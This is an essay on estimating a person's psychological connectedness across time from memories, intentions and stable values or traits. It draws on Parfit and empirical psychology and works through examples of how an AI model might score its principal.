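How much people appear to remember depends heavily on the unit of memory being tested. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, 30 people went through 30 events in a simulated environment and freely recalled about 54 per cent of them on average, whether researchers asked them immediately, after a week or after a month. Misra, Marconi and colleagues (2018), in *Minimal memory for details in real life events*, tested a much smaller unit, the one-second video clip. Participants wore a camera while walking for about an hour, either outdoors or through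 a museum. The next day they watched clips, half from their own walk and half from someone else's walk along the same route, and said which were theirs. They were right 56 per cent of the time for the outdoor walk and 63 per cent for the museum walk, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

So people can remember about half of an experience or almost none of it, depending on whether we count events or seconds. The result also depends on the type of test. At one month, the virtual-reality participants recognised 88 per cent of the events, though they had recalled only 54 per cent unprompted. Free recall therefore gives a lower bound on what someone has kept. The particular events recalled also varied between tests. Participants recalled about 16 of the 30 events each time, but on average only about 11 came up in every test.

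An assistant's log can list the events a person might remember, but connectedness concerns experiences. The log may show that a man dined with his brother-in-law on 5 March, but not that he was bored or spent the meal composing a letter in his head, unless he said so. Misra and colleagues came a little closer to recording experience by tracking where people looked during a museum walk. Participants were better at recognising clips in which they had looked at someone talking, a distinctive object or a painting, so two people with identical logs could have quite different things to remember.

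Asking people to keep their own list creates a different bias. Welch and colleagues had 41 young adults describe three events from each day for two weeks, then tested them about two weeks later. Participants chose which events to report, so the retention rate excludes anything they had already forgotten by evening.

Comparing how much a man remembers from different periods is safer than estimating the absolute share he remembers from any one of them. If his log follows the same rule for what to include throughout his life, the assistant can draw events at random from two periods and compare how many he remembers. The comparison fails if the logging changes. A man with a sparse diary at twenty-five and a minute-by-minute log at forty-five will seem to have forgotten far more of his middle age than of his youth, because the diary recorded only what struck him.

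Asking about an event can change how well a person remembers it, so the assistant also has to be careful about how often it asks. Misra and colleagues retested the outdoor group about three months later and found scores no lower than on the first day, and they point out that an earlier test can keep a memory strong. Lying about an event can weaken a person's memory of it, and pretending to have forgotten it may do the same. In *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, participants later recalled 33 per cent of the key details about places they had lied about, compared with 46 per cent for places they had described truthfully. Instead of asking about the signing every January, an assistant would do better to set aside a random sample of events and not ask about them until it needs the estimate.

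### False and reconstructed memories

Diamond stresses that his participants recalled their experiences with no misinformation, no similar events to confuse with the real ones and no leading questions. The landowner's memory of the signing has been more exposed to distortion, because he has told the story for 25 years to people who reacted to it and has heard his wife's version.

Researchers can reproduce part of this in the laboratory. In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, people saw eight events in pictures and then read fifty sentences about each one, supposedly by another eyewitness. They were not warned that the sentences might contradict the pictures. The misinformation altered their memory of the details. People can also report remembering things that never happened. *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news* found that about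 23 per cent of participants remembered at least one news story the researchers had made up.

A memory of something the person never experienced adds nothing to $M$, but a distorted memory of a real experience may still be a link. If the landowner remembers the signing because he was there, he is connected to that evening even if his wife's account has changed the colour of the curtains in his memory. Fivush and Grysman (2026) argue that accuracy and reconstruction are complementary, and that autobiographical memories combine details of particular episodes with general scripts learned from one's culture. An estimator should therefore not reject a whole memory because parts of it are wrong.

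Made-up events can also help an estimator by showing how readily someone says yes. Misra and colleagues' design allows for this by including other people's clips. On the outdoor walk, people claimed 53 per cent of their own clips and 42 per cent of other people's, so real recognition can account for a difference of only about 11 percentage points. An assistant could similarly mix invented events with events from the landowner's log.

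The invented events would have to be as plausible as the real ones. In the fake-news study, only about 6 per cent of people who saw a false story about chilli peppers said they remembered it, compared with about 25 per cent for a false story about a contact-tracing app. People also found the app story about as believable as the true ones. However, after hearing about a plausible invented event, the landowner might come to remember it.

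### Losing memories without losing character

In the 1950s, a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison, whom researchers knew for decades as H.M., could not retain the events of his daily life. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could not find his way to the hospital bathroom or recognise the staff, and that he had also lost some earlier memories, including the death of his favourite uncle three years before. His personality and general knowledge were unimpaired. He could learn new motor skills, and he eventually formed a mental map of his house by walking from room to room.

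A score based only on retained memories would show almost no connection between H.M. five years after the operation and H.M. ten years after it. That would be correct for memory, but it would badly underestimate his overall connectedness because it ignores his character and beliefs. Anyone who held that only memories matter would have to say that a man with the same temperament, knowledge and habits was almost as remote from his earlier self as a stranger.

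A less drastic version of this happens to everyone. Welch and colleagues found that people recalled routine events in less detail than new or occasional ones, and less consistently with their original descriptions. If the landowner spends his thirties doing the accounts every morning, he will remember few particular mornings, even though he may have changed less in that decade than in any other. A connectedness score based on retained memories therefore depends partly on how eventful the period was.

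People can also know about their earlier selves without remembering episodes. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* describes H.C., a 22-year-old woman with a congenitally small hippocampus, a structure in the medial temporal lobe. In tests, her memory for events was impaired, but her knowledge of facts, including facts about herself, was intact. The Autobiographical Interview would count such knowledge as external. That makes sense in a test of event memory, but a belief the landowner has held about himself since he was twenty-five may itself be a connection. An assistant that leaves external details out of the memory score has to count them somewhere else.

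### Forgotten crimes

Locke thought that people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten, a view the philosopher Peter Geach called "morally repugnant". Parfit, who reports both opinions, partly agreed with Geach. He wrote that mere loss of memory does not seem enough to remove desert, and that changes of character seem more relevant. He added that most arguments about desert would require knowing the nature and cause of any such change, and that forgetting would still be important on some of them.

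Two cases illustrate what Geach found repugnant. Suppose one man kills someone while drunk, remembers nothing the next morning and is otherwise exactly as he was. Another remembers his crime every day for forty years and has become gentle because of it. If desert depended on the memory score, the first man would deserve nothing and the second would deserve the full penalty. A follower of Locke could reply that punishing someone for an act he cannot recognise as his own is unfair. That reply is somewhat persuasive about the drunk man, but it gives no reason to punish the reformed man as severely as if he had never changed.

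The same reversal could occur with the land. Suppose the assistant sets $w$, the young man's weight in the earlier calculation, from the memory score alone. It would give the young man a large say if the landowner remembered the signing in perfect detail, even if he now thought it was idiotic. It would give the young man almost none if the landowner had lost all memory of his youth in an accident, even if he still held the socialist ideals that the young man called essential.

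A memory score can support a claim about memory. The assistant could report, for example, that the landowner freely recalled 30 of 200 events drawn at random from the records of his twenty-sixth year. It could add that he recognised many of the others, and that he claimed to recognise plausible invented events much less often. That would be good evidence that he still remembers part of what he experienced as a young man, provided he had not learned about the events from the records. A low score would show much less, because old age, a quiet decade or poor records could each cause one even if his plans and principles had not changed.

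## Persisting and completed intentions as evidence of connectedness

Parfit (1982) thought that nobody could act or plan without connections of memory and intention. For him, a connection of intention holds between an intention and the later act that carries it out. An easy way to measure these connections is to ask someone whether he still intends what he once intended, but this can miss completed intentions, because carrying out an intention usually ends it. A man who meant to repay his brother, and did so in March, no longer intends to repay him. A survey of surviving intentions would count this as a loss, although the repayment is a clear connection between his earlier and later selves.

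A lasting intention can also be a link, because Parfit's longer list of 1984 includes any psychological feature that a person keeps, but it may be a weak one. *Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005), a paper on whether theories like Parfit's are circular, treats dispositions to act, plan and work out means as distinctive of intending. A man who has meant for twenty years to write a book but has taken no steps towards it has shown few of these dispositions, and what has lasted may be little more than a habit of saying that he will write one.

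The causal condition applies here too, since an act can match an earlier intention without carrying it out. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), a dissertation chapter that tries to fill in Parfit's account of connections, Sarah intends to read all of Aristotle, fails for months to start, and gives up. Dr Megalos, a fanatical admirer of Aristotle, hears of this, imprisons her and threatens to kill her unless she reads the books. Her old intention helps cause her reading, because he would otherwise have had no reason to imprison her. The chapter still denies that there is a connection, because Sarah now reads to stay alive and her earlier motive has gone, not because the causal route is unusual.

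### Five outcomes

An assistant could assign one of five outcomes to each of its principal's earlier intentions. She has carried it out if she did what she intended because she had intended it. She still holds it if she has yet to act on it but means to. She has revised it if she changed part of it and kept the rest. She has abandoned it for a reason if she decided against it or found that she could not do it. She has forgotten it if she stopped remembering it without having given it up.

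Suppose that at forty, Ines, a teacher, tells her AI assistant ten things she intends to do, and the assistant checks on them five years later.

| Intention at forty | What happened by forty-five | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repay her brother's loan | She repaid it within weeks | Carried out |
| Learn to drive | She passed the test at forty-two | Carried out |
| Visit her aunt in Lisbon | She went last month | Carried out |
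| Learn Portuguese | She has a lesson every week | Still held |
| Write a life of her grandfather | She has written nothing | Still held |
| Run a marathon | She now plans to run half of one | Revised |
| Move to the coast | She now plans to move to a village inland | Revised |
| Apply to be head teacher | She decided that she would miss teaching | Abandoned for a reason |
| Teach for a year at her old school | The school closed | Abandoned for a reason |
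| Sort the family photographs | She has not thought of it since | Forgotten |

If $c$ is the number of intentions she carried out, $h$ the number she still holds, $v$ the number she revised and $n$ the total, her score is

$$I=\frac{c+h+\rho v}{n}$$

Here $\rho$ is the credit given to a revised intention, from 0 to 1. Ines has $c=3$, $h=2$, $v=2$ and $n=10$, so she scores 0.5 if revised intentions get no credit and 0.7 if they get full credit. She would score 0.2 on a measure that counted only the intentions she still holds in their original form.

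Using the same $\rho$ for every revision is crude. The half-marathon keeps most of what she had in mind at forty, but the inland village does so only if she just wanted to leave the city, rather than live by the sea.

Ines also had different reasons for abandoning the two intentions. She gave up the headship because she loves teaching, and if she loved it at forty too, the assistant should count that under her values rather than her intentions. She gave up her year at the old school because the school no longer existed. *Intentions and Personal Identity* gives the example of someone who intends to go to the theatre tomorrow evening and then learns that he will be executed at dawn. He can no longer intend to see the play, but we learn nothing about his character from that. It seems fairer to leave such cases out of $n$, which would raise Ines's lower score from 0.5 to 0.56.

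The formula also doesn't account for dates. Repaying the loan connects Ines at forty to Ines a few weeks later. Of the three acts, only the trip to Lisbon connects her at forty to herself at forty-five. If the assistant compares only those two ages, $c$ is 1 and her original score of 0.5 falls to 0.3. If it also removes the loan and the driving test from $n$, since she had no reason to do either twice, the score is 0.38.

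### How many intentions make up a plan

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as parts of larger plans. *Intentions and Personal Identity*, which draws on his work, gives the example of someone who plans to go shopping and, as steps in that plan, intends to find his wallet and intends to find his keys. This could count as one intention or three.

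The assistant could likewise count Ines's trip to Lisbon as five intentions: to ask for leave, renew her passport, book a flight, buy her aunt a present, and go. If it divides up only this plan, she has 14 intentions and has carried out or still holds nine, so her score without revisions rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If it instead divides the headship application into five steps, none of which she took, her score falls to 0.36, although Ines is the same in both cases.

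Whether a change counts as a revision also depends on how the plan is described. Her move looks like a revision only because she kept the broader plan to leave the city and dropped the narrower plan to live by the sea.

An assistant can reduce the problem by fixing the list of intentions at the earlier stage, in the principal's own words. On Bratman's account, plans are typically partial, meaning that people settle on an end and leave many of the steps for later. At forty, Ines probably had no intention to take any particular flight, and a step she added at forty-four can't link her to herself at forty. But some people plan in more detail than others from the start, and a more detailed plan can fail in more ways.

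Some evidence of this comes from Sweden. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,066 people who made resolutions for 2017. One group named a supporter and had monthly follow-ups. Another did the same, but also received advice to set specific goals and six interim ones. Success averaged 62.3 per cent in the first group and 52.5 per cent in the second. The researchers suggest that the interim goals gave people more deadlines to miss. However, the second group also received more emails and exercises, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dividing up the goals.

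### What becomes of people's intentions

In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) used a simpler version of the five outcomes. They recruited 2,000 Americans who had made a New Year's resolution and surveyed them four times, the last time in November. Of the 577 people who stayed to the end, 78.0 per cent said they were still pursuing their resolution, 12.3 per cent said they had quit and 9.7 per cent said they had achieved it.

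The study could not detect whether people had forgotten their resolutions, because each follow-up began by reminding them. An assistant would do better to ask an open question about old plans before it shows the list. Achieving a resolution was also not always permanent. Of the 577 people, 91 said at some point in the year that they had achieved theirs, but only 56 said so in November. Some may have misunderstood the question, though someone who loses ten kilos by April and regains them by November could reasonably answer yes the first time and no the second.

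People who enjoyed pursuing their resolution were more likely to stick to it, but how important, useful or life-changing they thought it was made no significant difference. A score based on completed intentions may therefore favour pleasant plans over the ones that mattered most to the earlier self.

Fewer people keep their resolutions over longer periods. Oscarsson and colleagues summarise an older study, by Norcross and Vangarelli, in which 77 per cent of 200 people had kept their resolutions after a week, 40 per cent after six months and 19 per cent after two years. In the Swedish experiment, 54.7 per cent of those who replied in December considered themselves successful. Nearly a third of participants did not reply, and if all of them had failed, the success rate for the whole group would be about 38 per cent.

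Some aims have no endpoint. The psychologist Robert Emmons calls them personal strivings, and his examples in *Striving for the Sacred* (2005) include appearing intelligent to others and keeping one's beagles happy and healthy. The right question about a striving is whether the person still has it. But Emmons's method of eliciting strivings favours aims that last. *A Three-Domain Personality Analysis of a Mentally Tough Athlete* describes researchers using it with a footballer, whom they asked for at least ten things he was typically trying to do, leaving out one-time concerns. Such a list is likely to look more stable than a list of the same man's plans, so an assistant should score strivings and plans separately.

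Repeated interviews can show whether a lasting aim has begun to affect what someone does. In *Patients' goals when initiating long-acting injectable buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder*, patients gave up to five interviews and tended to repeat the same goals. One patient wanted to travel and reconnect with family every time. Another repeatedly said she wanted to be a mental health support worker, and later enrolled on short courses and arranged to see a careers adviser. Her case is better evidence of a link between earlier and later selves because she had begun to act on her intention.

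Most research on whether people act on their intentions concerns health, and much of it concerns exercise. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 109 samples totalling 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing so. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that across seven studies of physical activity the correlation was 0.60 for people whose intentions had stayed the same and 0.27 for people whose intentions had changed. So if a person still holds an intention, that is some evidence that they will act on it, although it is by itself a poor measure of how closely their earlier and later selves are linked.

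These correlations probably overstate how much the intention contributes. Conner and Norman note that reviews of correlational studies find effects of 0.40 to 0.48, but that when researchers change people's intentions by experiment, the effects on behaviour are only 0.08 to 0.18. Habit may explain part of the difference, since someone who runs every morning will probably run tomorrow whatever they intend tonight. In *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*, a study of 3,559 people, later behaviour correlated at 0.45 with intention and at 0.60 with past behaviour.

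All these figures describe groups. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues point out in *Beyond the cross-section* (2025) that a relationship found across people need not hold within any one of them. They cite two studies in which about 50 and 71 per cent of the variation in exercise intentions was within individuals rather than between them. An assistant that asked only once might therefore record an intention as abandoned when it would return a few days later.

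### What an assistant could read, and what it would miss

Ines's messages might show that she promised her brother the money by Easter, and her bank records might show that she paid it. Her calendar would show the flight to Lisbon. Matches like these are convincing because the promise and the payment agree on the details, whereas many different acts would match an intention to "get fit". Jekauc and colleagues want researchers to match an intention and an act on target, action, context and time.

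Task lists are harder to interpret. If Ines deletes a task, she may have finished it, changed it or decided against it. She may also have given up long ago on a task that has been on her list for three years. The assistant could ask her, but asking can help create an intention. In *Self-Regulatory Goal Motivational Processes in Sustained New Year Resolution Pursuit*, 73.2 per cent of participants had decided on their resolution before the survey asked for one, 23.5 per cent had only partly decided, and 2.7 per cent had not decided at all.

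The worst gap in the evidence is the intentions she never states. She may intend to be more patient with her mother, or to leave her husband when the children have grown up, and neither will be in her calendar. She mostly writes down errands and appointments, so repeated entries such as dentist visits could outweigh everything else in the score. If a recorded intention leaves no further trace, the assistant should mark its outcome as unknown instead of assuming that she forgot, and report how many such cases there are.

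### The Russian's signed document

Suppose the Russian's wife refuses to let him revoke the document. The peasants get the land, as he planned at twenty-five, even though he has abandoned that intention for a reason and, at fifty, is doing his best to prevent the gift. An assistant that looked only at results would miss this and code the intention as carried out.

He did carry out a narrower intention at twenty-five, which was to sign the document. That connects the young man who planned the signing to the young man who signed, but it connects neither to the man of fifty, because the document disposes of his property without any act of his. He asks his wife to revoke it only because he once signed it, so his request is in a sense an effect of the old intention, but it doesn't carry that intention out. If he had disliked the gift at fifty but left the document alone because of what he had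 resolved at twenty-five, that would have been a real link between the two stages.

An assistant that acts on a person's behalf will produce many cases like this. If Ines at forty had told her assistant to repay the loan in monthly instalments for five years, the last payment would go out whether or not she still wanted to repay her brother. *Intentions and Personal Identity* distinguishes the direct link between an intention and one's own act from the indirect link created by arranging for somebody else to act. The assistant would have to distinguish the payments it made on her old instructions from those she made herself.

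The landowner's score also depends on how the assistant divides his plan. Suppose it lists five intentions: finding a lawyer, drafting the document, signing it, obtaining his wife's promise and making the gift. He has carried out all but the last, so he scores 0.8. If it lists only the gift, he scores 0.

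## Stable values and character traits as evidence of connectedness

A person usually still holds a value after acting on it, whereas an intention ends once it is carried out. A generous woman who gives her money away is still generous afterwards, so an assistant can sensibly ask whether its principal at fifty still has the values and traits he had at twenty-five. In the Russian's case, this evidence matters more than any other kind, because as a young man he said his ideals were essential to him.

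A trait is a typical way of thinking, feeling and behaving, while a value is something a person considers important. Psychologists often describe character using five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They have given the same people the same questionnaires for decades, so there is far more long-term data on traits than on memories or intentions, although most findings from this data are about groups.

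### Rank order in a group

Researchers usually measure stability with the retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's scores on the same measure at two times. It is high if people who scored higher than others the first time also did so the second time, even if everyone's score changed.

Suppose that 100 young landowners rate their concern for the poor out of ten, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. If every rating drops by three points over 25 years, the retest correlation is 1, even though every landowner has changed. If instead 99 ratings stay the same and one man's falls from 9 to 1, the correlation is still about 0.92. An assistant that applied the group's correlation to that man would conclude that he had hardly changed.

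Retest correlations do not measure shifts that everyone shares, and such shifts appear in real data. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* compared 244 medical students in their first and sixth years. For openness, the retest correlation was 0.62 and the average barely changed. For agreeableness, the correlation was 0.50, but the average rose by 0.72 standard deviations. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people and estimated that average extraversion is 0.78 standard deviations lower at age 90 than at 15, and average conscientiousness is 0.48 higher.

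Correlations between people's earlier and later trait scores, which measure the stability of rank order, are fairly high. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. For scores taken 6.7 years apart, the average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. A later meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used rank-order data on 178,503 people from studies published since 2005 and found little evidence that stability keeps rising after age 25. Researchers also disagree about the pattern in later life. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) traced part of this disagreement to researchers' choices of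 method.

Bleidorn's meta-analysis also found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. Concern for one's peasants is much narrower than agreeableness, so the landowner's assistant would overestimate how stable that concern is if it relied on the averages for broad traits.

Even a correlation of 0.74 may be too low for a judgement about one person. Breit (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, takes a retest correlation of 0.80 as the minimum for diagnostic decisions about individuals. Adults' cognitive abilities meet that standard over more than five years. None of Roberts and DelVecchio's averages for personality reaches 0.80, though their interval is slightly longer.

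### Correcting for measurement error

Some of the apparent change between two questionnaires is only error. People misread a question, or answer it in a bad mood. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that is not error, and researchers use it to estimate what the retest correlation would be if there were none:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

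Here $r_{12}$ is the observed retest correlation, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the reliabilities at the two times. If the observed correlation is 0.70 and both reliabilities are 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875.

The correction depends heavily on the reliabilities. If a researcher mistakenly put them at 0.65, the corrected correlation would be 1.08, which is impossible. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) corrects 20-year correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 to estimates of 0.83 and above. These imply an annual stability of more than 0.99, compared with an older estimate of 0.98. Over 20 years, an annual stability of 0.98 produces a correlation of 0.67, while 0.99 produces 0.82. According to the same post, three rounds of measurement are too few to test the model behind the correction.

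More importantly, the correction adjusts the group's correlation but does not remove the error from anyone's scores. In the same example, if the standard deviation is 1 at both times and the errors are independent of each other, the variance of the observed changes is $2(1-0.70)=0.60$. Error contributes 0.20 at each time, or 0.40 in total, so two thirds of the variance in observed change is error. Among people whose true scores have not moved, 95% would show a change of less than about 1.24 standard deviations in either direction, so one of them could easily seem to have risen or fallen by a whole standard deviation.

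An assistant could reduce this by measuring more often. If it averaged four questionnaires at each age, and their errors were independent, the 1.24 would fall to 0.62. It could give the landowner extra questionnaires at fifty, but it's too late to collect three more from him as a young man.

### Retest correlations over decades

Yearly stabilities that compound indefinitely would eventually bring the retest correlation down to zero. In practice it seems to level off. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, fitted a model that divides the variation between people into a stable part, a changing part and error. In a simplified form, the correlation after $t$ years is

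$$r(t)=R\,\big[(1-q)+q\,g^{t}\big]$$

where $R$ is the measure's reliability, $q$ is the changing share of the reliable variation, and $g$ is how strongly that changing part carries over from one year to the next. For personality traits, they estimated that $q$ is 0.17, so 83 per cent of the reliable variation is stable. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood, $q$ was between 0.42 and 0.56. If $R$ is 0.80, the correlation for traits would start near 0.80 and settle at about 0.66, while the correlations for the other measures would settle between 0.35 and 0.46. An assistant should therefore not treat a man's contentment at two ages as though it were part of his character.

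The level at which retest correlations for traits settle is uncertain. Fraley and Roberts (2005) modelled these correlations as the result of three processes: chance events lower them, constant influences such as genes sustain them, and people's interactions with their surroundings can raise them. Wright and Jackson (2022) report in *Are Some People More Consistent?* that the correlation in this analysis levelled off at only about 0.25, but they point out that the data included nobody over 30. The landowner's interval runs from age 25 to 50, so neither 0.25 nor 0.66 clearly applies to him.

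Some of this stability may not meet the causal condition. If a man is quick-tempered at both ages because of his genes, his later temper may not depend on his earlier temper, as with the steward's audited honesty. But if a cautious young man chooses a quiet job, and the job keeps him cautious, his later caution does depend on his earlier caution. Both kinds of stability would raise a retest correlation.

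### Comparing a man with himself

A more direct method compares a person's earlier answers with their later ones, rather than with other people's answers. Each set of answers is a profile, and the two profiles correlate strongly if the person rated the same items high and the same items low both times.

Unrelated people's profiles also correlate, because most people rate themselves as more friendly than lazy. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, illustrate this with a fictional man, Tim, who scores 5 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Tim's raw scores, like nearly everyone's, are higher for friendliness than for laziness. Subtracting the average scores leaves +2, +1 and −1, which shows that Tim is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than average.

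The psychologist Lee Cronbach addressed a form of this problem in the 1950s in his work on how well people judge one another, including *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*. People can predict a stranger's answers quite well by guessing what people in general would answer, so Cronbach separated accuracy about the average from accuracy about the individual. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) treats the problem more generally, distinguishing overall similarity, closeness to the average profile, and similarity in what sets a person apart.

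Baseline overlap can hide a complete reversal. Suppose the landowner rates the importance of five things, each out of ten, at two different times, and the population's average ratings are the same both times. The figures are invented.

| Value | Population mean | At 25 | At 50 | At 25, minus mean | At 50, minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 9 | 10 | 8 | +1 | −1 |
| Family | 7 | 6 | 8 | −1 | +1 |
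| Friendship | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 3 | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Luxury | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

The correlation between his two raw profiles is

$$\frac{(5)(3)+(1)(3)+(0)(0)+(-1)(-3)+(-5)(-3)}{\sqrt{52\times 36}}=\frac{36}{43.3}\approx 0.83$$

Each bracket shows how far a rating is from his own average of 5. An assistant that relied on this calculation alone would overstate how well his values had lasted, because nearly everyone puts fairness near the top and luxury near the bottom. After subtracting each value's population mean, the correlation is exactly −1. At twenty-five he cared more than most people about fairness and equality and less about family and luxury, and by fifty this had reversed.

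The adjusted correlation of −1 is fragile because it rests on departures of a single point from the mean. If he had rated equality at 4 instead of 2 at fifty, the raw correlation would have risen only from 0.83 to 0.90, but the adjusted one would have risen from −1 to about −0.56. Subtracting the mean removes most of what the two profiles have in common but not the errors, so the adjusted figure needs many more than five items to be reliable.

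Wright and Jackson did the same subtraction with real data on 21,616 adults from four national surveys. The first two rounds of questions were about four years apart in three of the surveys and closer together in the Dutch one. They found the baseline overlap by pairing each person's first profile with a randomly chosen person's second profile.

| Survey | Same person, raw | Random pair, raw | Same person, mean subtracted | Random pair, mean subtracted |
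|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Australia | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| United States | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Netherlands | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

So a good part of the raw resemblance between a person's two profiles is resemblance to people in general, though plenty remains after subtracting it. A shortcut that gives nearly the same averages is to subtract the random-pair correlation from the raw one, then divide by one minus the random-pair correlation. For the Netherlands this gives (0.65 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or 0.51. But the result can be badly misleading for an individual. If random pairs correlated at 0.80 on the landowner's five values, the shortcut would turn his 0.83 into about 0.15, which would not show that his departures from the average had reversed.

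People also varied widely around these averages. The raw correlations had standard deviations of about 0.2, and a few people's second profiles were almost the opposite of their first, perhaps because they answered carelessly. People aged 30 or under were less consistent, by 0.05 to 0.11. Wright and Jackson also found that people who changed little between one pair of surveys tended to change little between the next. An assistant could therefore check how consistent its principal has been over short periods before deciding what to expect of him over long ones.

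To judge who had really changed, the researchers simulated 50,000 people whose profiles had not changed but whose answers contained as much error as the real ones. They counted a real person's profile as changed in shape if it had moved further than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. By this test, 17 per cent of the Germans and 60 per cent of the Dutch had changed. Most of that gap may come from differences between the surveys, which used different questions and had different amounts of error, rather than between Germans and the Dutch. The cut-off was equivalent to a profile correlation of 0.36 in the German survey and 0.72 in the Dutch one, so a person whose profiles correlated at 0.5 would have counted as unchanged in Germany but changed in the Netherlands.

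### What subtracting the average can and cannot do

If someone's values exactly match the population average, the adjusted correlation is undefined because he has no departures from the average to correlate. But he can still have lasting values. He may have been kind since he was a boy, and his kindness at fifty may come from his kindness at twenty-five, however common kindness is. Subtracting the average removes resemblance that is weak evidence of a link, but doesn't affect the link itself. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Personality Profile Stability* describes closeness to the average person as a psychological characteristic in itself and reports that it is relatively stable over time.

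Self-esteem and liking can also bring a description closer to the average. Borkenau and Leising report that people with higher self-esteem describe themselves in more typical terms, because the typical self-description is flattering, and that people describe those they like in the same way. If the landowner's self-esteem rises, his answers could move towards the average even if his character stays the same. If the assistant builds the young man's profile from his wife's letters, the profile may describe a generally admirable person.

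The choice of which average to subtract affects how much a person seems to have changed. Wright and Jackson subtracted a separate average for each round of questions, which removed any change common to everyone. Suppose the landowner's whole class lost interest in reform over those 25 years. If he lost interest at the same rate as his neighbours, this method would make him seem unchanged, even though he had lost the ideals he held as a young man. For estimating connectedness, one fixed average seems better, or at least the assistant should report the shared change alongside the personal one.

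A profile correlation also doesn't measure how strongly someone holds his values. Suppose the landowner's ratings at fifty were 7.5, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 2.5, each half as far from the midpoint as at twenty-five. His raw profiles would correlate at 1, even though he might no longer give up any land for equality. To detect such changes, researchers also add up the squared differences between the two sets of ratings, which come to 13 here and 16 for the man whose departures from the average reversed. Reversing the direction in which a trait is scored, for instance from neuroticism to emotional stability, will also nearly always change the profile correlation, as Wright and Jackson note.

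These measures can give quite different impressions of the same people. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, gave personality questionnaires to 234 Spanish adolescents at 12 and again at 15. About 90 per cent had consistent profiles, but the group's rank order was only moderately stable, and on average the adolescents became less agreeable and less conscientious.

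### Values that waver and values that change

Research on values often uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), have compatible aims, while opposite values, such as universalism and power, have conflicting ones. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Taciano Milfont and colleagues, 2016) followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that they largely kept their rank relative to one another on these values. That period is much shorter than the 25 years in the landowner's case.

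Anat Bardi and colleagues found in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009) that when one value gains importance, its neighbours on the circle tend to gain a little and its opposites tend to lose. If the landowner comes to care more about power, he will probably also care more about achievement and less about universalism. An assistant that treated the ten values as separate links could count a single change of outlook three or four times.

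A person who answers a survey question differently at a later date may not have changed in a lasting way. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how opinions develop. In the first, people update their opinions and the updates last, while in the second, their answers fluctuate around settled dispositions formed early in life.

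Asking people the same questions three times can show which model fits better. If updates last, a person's second answer best predicts the third, and the first adds little. If answers only vary around a settled disposition, the first predicts the third as well as the second does. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and found that the settled disposition model fitted better. Most of the change they saw was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

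An assistant should therefore be slow to report a lost connection when it has only two answers, because a rating that has dropped may return to near its earlier level. Suppose the young man rates land reform at 9, then at 5 two years later. If he rates it at 8 after another two years, the 5 was probably caused by something temporary, such as a bad week or a bad harvest. If he rates it at 5 again, the drop looks more like a change of mind.

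However, Kiley and Vaisey's panels each covered only four years, and socialism is the kind of high-profile issue on which they found more lasting change. A drift of a twentieth of a point a year would be hard to detect in four years but would add up to more than a point by the time the landowner is fifty. Their finding of settled dispositions also applies to most people on most questions, and the landowner who loses his ideals may be an exception.

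### Moral traits and the sense that someone is the same person

So far every item has counted equally, but people think some changes of character matter more than others to who someone is. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols described people who had lost or changed some part of their minds and asked participants how far each was still the same person; moral traits mattered most. Ru's *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people recognise a changed robot companion, summarises the five experiments and adds that autobiographical and emotional memories were also highly relevant.

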